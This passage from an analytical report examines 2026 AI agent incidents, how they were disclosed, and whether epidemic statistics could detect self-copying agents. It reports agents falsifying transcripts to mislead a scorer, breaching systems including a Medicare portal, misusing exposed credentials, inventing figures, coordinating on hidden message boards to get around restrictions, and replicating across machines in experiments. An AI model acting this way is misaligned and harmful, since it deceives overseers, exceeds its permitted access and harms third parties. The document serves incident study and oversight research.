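Even the developer's records can be wrong. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents replaced the command they appeared to run with a different one to mislead the automated scorer. All the falsification the investigators saw was on a small scale, but it still means that the subjects of the surveillance altered some of the data, which a virus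 cannot do.

### How long the 2026 cases took

The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face published its account three days later. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Forlini's July article gives 9 July as the start of the attack, but her article on OpenAI's later report gives 8 July as the start of the attack's main phase.

The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public files. This happened on 18 June US time,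 early on 19 June in Australia.

The portal belongs to Services Australia, and nothing in the documents suggests that the agency noticed the intrusion before OpenAI wrote to it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The case therefore first appears in OpenAI's records 54 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI told the agency 29 days after that.

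Government staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about it on 19 September, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he said OpenAI had taken far too long to inform the government.

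Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. The earliest of these tests took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

There is less evidence about Google. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incident happened a month before.

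| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Peak 11–13 July | 16 July, with the developer named on 21 July | Victim, then developer | 5 days from the start of the peak, 10 until the developer was named |
| UK government tests | 28 July | 4 August | Tester | 1 week |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Late September | Victim's government | 14 weeks |
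| Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July | Developer | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Google's test | May | By late September | Not clear | 4 months |

The two cases that a victim or an outside tester disclosed had the shortest delays. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a developer that alone knows of an incident can investigate for as long as it likes. The typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests, since incidents with the longest delays are not public yet. These cases happened between April and July but all became public between mid-July and late September, so the increase looks more sudden when they are dated by disclosure.

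### Deciding whether to tell anyone

OpenAI did not at first disclose that its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. OffSeq's *OpenAI admits it didn't disclose rogue AI wiki hijacking incident* (2026) summarises the company's explanation that it had treated the activity as misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) and not as a security breach. The same event could therefore be reportable or not depending on which team classified it, and OpenAI acknowledged that misalignment and security breaches were getting harder to tell apart.

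On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need some investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable, so the most serious incidents are the most likely to be reported late.

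OpenAI published six earlier cases on the same day. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists their discovery dates. In one case, discovered on 25 May and published 114 days later, an agent used an exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find. OpenAI published cases discovered on 9 July and 9 August after 69 and 38 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the six to October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it as a source.

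The framework also changes what counts as a case. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) notes that an incident no longer has to harm anyone or form part of a pattern. This broader definition will produce more reports even if agents behave as before, just as reports rise when a disease becomes notifiable. The Indian Express adds that no industry-wide standard exists, so counts from different developers are not comparable.

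Victims can also have reasons to stay quiet. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Other victims may never be named. OpenAI (2026) states that agents in the Hugging Face incident used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and "a few accounts" in other evaluations. It notified the owners directly and did not name the services.

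Independent investigators can check a developer's account, but only on terms that the developer accepts. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. Their investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July, left out the earlier incidents and did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR wants future investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether training caused the behaviour. It estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

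### What the law requires

Three laws deal directly with incidents involving the most capable AI models. The table shows their position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
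| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | State authorities | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |

No US legislation required OpenAI to publicly disclose incidents such as the German wiki (Fortune, 2026), but SB 53 requires confidential reports of "critical safety incidents". The law defines these narrowly. They include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke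 such deception.

The Medicare breach probably meets none of these definitions, because nobody was hurt and there is no evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack meets one. The agents evaded controls and falsified records during a test of hacking, not of deception, but they were trying to fool the scorer, and lawyers could argue about how much the attack raised the risk of catastrophe. The public would not necessarily know if OpenAI had filed a report. The state has to publish anonymous summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

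Fortune gives the EU reporting deadlines as 15 days in general and two days for the most severe incidents. These limits come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the law, as Article 55 sets no number of days. A "serious incident" under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Many unauthorised actions by agents would not meet this definition. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

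A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten the time an incident goes unnoticed. If a 15-day rule had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August. That is two weeks earlier than the email but still 70 days after the agent entered the portal, and 55 of those days would have passed before OpenAI discovered the breach.

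None of the three laws requires a cloud provider to report what a customer's agent does, unless the provider also develops a model that the law covers. SB 53 provides a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, which a host could use voluntarily. General cybersecurity law goes further in some places. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers to give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, but it covers breaches and disruption of their own systems and services. Modal's infrastructure was intact, so such a rule would probably not have applied to it. Victims may also have to report, for example under the EU's data protection law if an intrusion exposes personal data.

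### What counts as one incident

A database could record the Hugging Face attack as one incident or as several hundred. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 8 July. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board that other agents had improvised inside Artifactory, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

| What the analyst counts | Number in the Hugging Face attack |
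|---|---|
| Coordinated attacks | 1 |
| Outside services whose systems or accounts the agents entered | 5 |
| Participating agents | About 700 |
| Recorded actions by the attackers | More than 17,000 |

The 700 agents did not act independently, so they resemble a cluster of linked infections more than 700 unrelated ones. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase, over 90% quickly joined in. They shared credentials, divided up the work and recruited others. The count also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched, so a test with twice as many could have produced twice the count even if each agent behaved the same way.

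Counting each coordinated attack once avoids this, but someone then has to decide when the attack began. Agents had already used Artifactory to exchange messages in May, and on 26 May they found a way to reach the internet through it. On 4 July their activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the compromised credentials and fixed the flaw, but four days later agents found another way to communicate. The table of contents of OpenAI's technical report places the events of May and early July under activity before the incident, but an analyst could equally count three incidents, or one that lasted more than two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company concluded in hindsight that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

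A count of victims would be more stable, because an organisation either suffered an intrusion or did not. But it would miss agents that escape their restrictions without reaching anyone else, and it would count Anthropic's single disclosure as three incidents. A database has to use the same counting rule every year, because a change would alter both the number of incidents and how strongly they cluster.

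### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on submissions. Anyone can send in a link to a published report, and editors decide whether it describes harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. They give each incident a number and attach further reports about the same event to it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a mostly automated monitor, in which software searches news articles for incidents and groups articles that appear to describe the same one. The OECD distinguishes incidents, where an AI system caused harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could have.

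The AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection of incidents and controversies, also depends largely on public reports. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a scheme for companies to share incidents confidentially. The scheme can therefore cover cases that never reach the press, but outsiders cannot use it to count them.

Because the databases depend on the news, publicity affects what they record. An attack by a famous company's agent produces hundreds of articles, while an agent that deletes files at a small firm may produce none. After a prominent case, journalists look for others and companies search their old records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the review it began after the Hugging Face incident. A database would therefore show more incidents after July 2026 partly because people had started looking for them, as doctors may have done with mumps in 2006.

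The 2026 disclosures show that trackers built on published reports were missing at least five incidents on 30 June. These incidents had already happened but became public only later. They were the earliest of Anthropic's breaches, Google's test in May, the Medicare intrusion and two of the cases that OpenAI published in September. One of the OpenAI cases was the agent with the exposed access key. In the other, in April, an agent uploaded files to the public internet to share them with other agents. These five do not give a reporting probability, because the total number of unreported incidents remains unknown.

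Capture-recapture would not give the total number of incidents if the two lists were the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Both draw on the news, so an incident with wide coverage is likely to be on both and an undisclosed one is on neither. The method would estimate the number of publicised incidents and give little information about the rest. A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on publicity, such as confidential reports to regulators or the findings of security firms.

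### Tests in which the number of runs is known

None of these databases records how often agents had the opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI cautioned that its six cases do not show how common such behaviour is. Its review of billions of runs could in principle supply a rate, but only if OpenAI published the number of cases found, the number of runs of each type and an estimate of how many cases the review missed.

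A controlled test can measure how often an AI agent misbehaves without relying on reports. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated computer network, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The institute sets up and observes every run, so differences in companies' willingness to report cannot explain the gap. The uncertainty can also be calculated. For example, if a model did this in 14 of 48 runs, the rate would be 29.2% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

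The institute's own tests have also produced unplanned incidents. On 4 August it disclosed a 28 July incident in which agents from seven models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs, according to the incident tracker Rankiteo. This could count as one incident, 10 or 19, depending on the counting rule. On the same day OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models exceeding the intended limits of their tests. Outside testers can therefore notice and report incidents without waiting for the developer to search its records.

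Rates measured in tests do not carry over directly to ordinary use. The institute chose the scenario and switched off protections that the public version has, and Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real. Rankiteo reports that Astra attacked even when it was unsure. The missing protections would make the measured rate too high, but a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would make it too low. Repeating the same test on each new model would still show whether the tendency is growing. A count of voluntary disclosures can show this only if the willingness to disclose stays constant.

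## What slowing-down statistics could show from AI incident counts

Slowing-down statistics track chains in which one case leads to the next, but most recorded incidents with AI agents are not part of such a chain. For example, the agent that took files from the Medicare portal did not produce another agent that did the same. The statistics would become relevant if agents began to copy themselves from computer to computer, which several researchers have compared to an epidemic or a growing animal population.

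### From infections to copies

In the birth-death-immigration model, importation (ν) would be the rate at which agents start running outside anyone's control. Transmission (λ) would be the rate at which each of these agents copies itself, and removal (η) would be the rate at which people shut each one down. R would be the average number of copies an agent makes before it is shut down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the security lab Palisade Research, describes two routes for importation: a person may release a self-copying agent on purpose, or an agent may escape on its own initiative.

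R depends on the ratio of the copying rate to the shutdown rate, so an agent that copies itself slowly can still have a high R. An agent that copied itself once a month and ran for a year before anyone stopped it would have an R of 12.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, come closest to this mapping. They count every active AI system that can help add others, including existing agents that join the group. A copied file of model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) counts only once it is running. In each time interval, an agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The population grows if κq is larger than μ, so R is κq/μ. If 10% of attempts succeed and replacing the losses would take a 20% success rate, R is 0.5.

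Two other studies apply epidemic models to text that passes between agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested an attack that spreads from one agent to the next and projected the results to a population of 40,000 agents. If each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and the attack works on 40% of them, the lowest success rate among the models tested, each infected agent infects two more per cycle. If people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, R is about 21 and about 95% of the population ends up infected. People would have to clean up two thirds per cycle to bring R down to 1. Early warning would not help against such an attack, because R would be far above 1 from the start, as with Ebola.

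*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats each agent session as an individual. A session can turn rogue spontaneously, which corresponds to importation, or after receiving harmful material from another session. The measurements cover only harmful actions by agents on selected tasks, so the natural rate of importation is unknown.

### Copying outside tests

The public evidence of self-copying comes from experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate of the leading models in Palisade's tests rose from 6% to 81% in a year. One agent hopped between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. Palisade's simulator, which assumes an unlimited supply of such targets,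 produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, a figure Palisade describes as an upper limit. At that rate the number of copies doubles in under an hour, too fast for weekly reports to give any warning.

Researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions built a prototype virus that runs its AI model on the computers it takes over. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, described it as self-sustaining in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*.

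A common objection is that capable models are too large to move around unnoticed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company network to swinging a ball and chain in a china shop. He also said in May that he knew of nobody who had done this outside tests with a locally run language model.

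Anthropic addressed that objection on 12 October with experiments on small models and cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the separate steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests that left out some security steps. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly but to be hard to stop, because there is no central point where anyone could switch them off.

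Outside experts disagree about how serious this is. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the paper is interesting but contains "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the scenario is worth studying but nobody knows how likely it is.

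Real attacks have become more automated. Google found a criminal system that compares software before and after a security update, works out the flaw and attacks it without supervision. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* doesn't describe the system copying itself, and its human operator seems to have been mainly interested in French websites.

If agents outside tests do not copy themselves, λ is zero and every recorded incident is an importation. The normalised second factorial moment (F) is then 1 and the autocorrelation is 0. A rising count then means more escapes or better reporting, and there is no approaching threshold for the statistics to detect.

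### Where the comparison breaks down

Even if AI agents began copying themselves, they would differ from a virus in ways that affect the statistics. Agents can work together, so R depends on how many there are. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a larger group searches more routes into a computer system and pools what it finds, so its attempts succeed more often. In their illustration, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but must succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses. By their formula, R is 0.5 for 16 agents, about 0.8 for 100 and 1 for about 463. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it.

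Slowing-down theory assumes that R approaches 1 gradually. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a single release of 500 agents would exceed the threshold at once, even after years of records from small groups had shown an R of about 0.5. This result depends on losses staying proportional to group size, and Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a larger group might be easier to detect. They do not claim that any current population is near its critical size. OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity tasks for groups of up to 16 agents, but it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

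Shutdowns can also come in bursts, as when OpenAI closed the agents' first message board and revoked their credentials. Suppose λ is 0.9 and η is 1 per week, and about once every ten weeks someone fixes a flaw and stops every copy. Fluctuations fade at a rate of 1 + 0.1 − 0.9, or 0.2 per week, so the decay time is 5 weeks, compared with 10 without these fixes. With λ at 1.05, the copies would multiply between fixes, yet the series would still look stable, with a decay time of 20 weeks, as long as people kept finding and fixing the flaws.

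A new model or a newly found flaw can change every copy of an AI at once, whereas a virus changes one infection at a time. If R were 0.1 at Palisade's 6% success rate and rose in proportion to that rate, it would be 1.35 at 81%. A developer could make that change with a single release, so R could pass 1 without a gradual approach to observe.

An incident report may come months after the agent has stopped, so it marks a removal far less closely than a case report does. Victims also fail to notice many incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic could find them in its own records. No developer would have such records for a copy running on stolen computers, so the incidents that matter most here would probably be the least likely to be reported.

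Incidents that don't involve copying would also obscure the signal. F − 1 is proportional to the square of the share of reports that come from copying. If that share were one in ten, F at λ = 0.9 would be 1.01 instead of 1.87. To count copying cases separately, analysts would need a database that records whether each incident involved copying.

### An invented example

Suppose these problems did not exist. One agent a week starts running outside anyone's control (ν = 1 per week), people shut each agent down after a week on average (η = 1 per week), and 5% of shutdowns appear in a database as weekly totals. In one scenario, the rate λ at which agents copy themselves rises from 0.5 to 0.9 per week. In the other, λ stays at 0.5 while the share of shutdowns reported rises from 5% to 25%.

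| Weekly reports | Start (λ = 0.5, 5% reported) | More copying (λ = 0.9, 5% reported) | Better reporting (λ = 0.5, 25% reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Normalised second factorial moment, F | 1.43 | 1.87 | 1.43 |
| True decay time (weeks) | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The mean ends at the same value in both histories, and the variance differs only slightly. With unlimited data, F and the decay time would distinguish the two histories, as with disease reports.

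The last 52 weeks of either history contain about 26 reports. F depends on how many pairs of reports fall in the same week. The expected number is about 12 if copying increased and 9 if reporting improved, but chance alone typically moves a count of nine by three or more. In the first 52 weeks of either history, the expected number is 0.4, and about seven in ten such windows contain no pairs, which makes the estimate of F zero. O’Dea and Drake found F too noisy even in a one-year window with ten times as many reports.

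The autocorrelation is slightly more useful for telling more copying from better reporting. Its values in the two cases differ by about 0.15, and the random error for 52 weeks is about 0.14. An analyst would see a smaller difference because slow fluctuations also shift the window's average, so the estimates would average about 0.19 with more copying and 0.10 with better reporting. An analyst who chose the explanation with the nearer average would be wrong more than a third of the time.

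Averaging the correlations at the first four lags helps tell the two processes apart, because the slower one's correlations fade less. The expected average is about 0.15 for the slower process and 0.04 for the faster one, each with an error of about 0.07, so we would pick the wrong process about one time in five. The real error rate is probably higher, since some years by chance contain no long chain.

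These comparisons also assume that the analyst knows how often agents escape. If one agent escaped every three weeks instead of every week, and 75% of shutdowns were in the database, λ = 0.5 would again give a mean of 0.5 and an autocorrelation of 0.28. Only F and the decay time would differ, and a year of data is too short to measure either.

Three years of weekly data would cut the error of the autocorrelation to 0.08. But λ would have to stay nearly constant throughout, and Palisade's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in one year. Averaging over many places would not help much either, because the series would not be independent if copies crossed borders as easily as Palisade's did.

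### What each fault does to the statistics

The next table shows the effects that flaws in the record can have when there is no copying. Each row describes one year of weekly reports of otherwise unrelated incidents.

| Situation, with no copying | Mean weekly reports | F | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reporting | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new legal duty raises reports from 0.1 to 0.5 a week halfway through the year | 0.3 | 1.44 | 0.11 |
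| Press attention multiplies reports by five for eight weeks | 0.16 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| A developer publishes 20 incidents in one week and nothing else | 0.38 | 49 | −0.02 |
| Five agents act together about once every ten weeks, and each counts as an incident | 0.5 | 9 | 0 |

Having few reports harms the correlations most. Distinguishing an autocorrelation of 0.03 from zero would take nearly 90 years of weekly data. The mean is the easiest statistic to estimate from few reports, but every other fault in the data distorts it.

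A new legal duty to report incidents permanently raises the mean and the variance. It also distorts F temporarily, as any sudden change in reporting does. If agents copied themselves at λ = 0.5 throughout the window, a fivefold jump in reporting midway through would raise F from 1.43 to about 2.06. An increase in λ to 0.9 would raise F only to 1.87.

Surges of media attention are harder to recognise, because reports rise and then fade as they would in a chain of copies. The autocorrelation and fitted decay time then partly measure how long journalists stay interested. An analyst could check whether reports of unrelated kinds of AI incident rose in the same weeks, which would suggest that attention caused the rise.

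The effect of late disclosure depends on how the database dates its entries. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of people misusing its models from December 2025 to August 2026. Dating these cases by publication puts them all in one week and makes F very large. Dating them by occurrence avoids this but leaves the latest months incomplete, as late case reports do in epidemic data.

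Mislabelled events affect incident counts much as false positives affect disease case counts, and the effect depends on their timing. TechRadar reported that after updates to the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of claimed attack programs appeared that did not work and were probably AI-made. A burst like that affects the counts in the same way as a surge of attention. A steady stream of false reports weakens the signal. If unrelated false reports made up half of the record at λ = 0.9, with 0.5 true reports a week, F would fall from 1.87 to 1.22 and the autocorrelation from 0.28 to 0.17.

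### What incident counts are still good for

The records still have many uses that do not depend on a trend. A single well-documented incident shows that something can happen and how. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, while Axios reports that Anthropic's agents had access because of how the testing environment was set up. The two cases call for different repairs, and developers can make both without knowing how many similar incidents went unreported. Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing its cases, saying it hopes that other developers will recognise the patterns on their own platforms and that governments will get a clearer view of new threats (Associated Press, 2026).

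Mandiant, Google's security firm, dealt with several cases in 2026 in which criminals used victims' accounts to run AI models, at a cost of more than $100,000 a day and up to $1 million in total. Crawley and Tanaka list stolen access to models as one way for agents to add more agents, so these cases give a rough idea of how much computing power a self-copying agent could obtain before anyone noticed.

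If copying does begin, trying to trace every copy descended from each escape would reveal more than counting weekly reports. Below the threshold, R equals the share of cases that come from transmission. If ten escapes led to 12 running agents in all, two of the 12 would be copies, and R would be 2/12, or 0.17. This estimate doesn't require a long time series or a constant reporting rate. It does require investigators to find most of the copies, because missed copies make the chains look shorter and R look lower.

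Controlled tests could supplement incident counts. Crawley and Tanaka propose gradually enlarging groups of agents in a closed environment and measuring how often the agents succeed in adding others at each size. Developers would also need to know how many agents each success adds and how quickly people shut down unauthorised agents. They could then calculate the critical size for each new generation of models before deploying groups larger than those they had tested.
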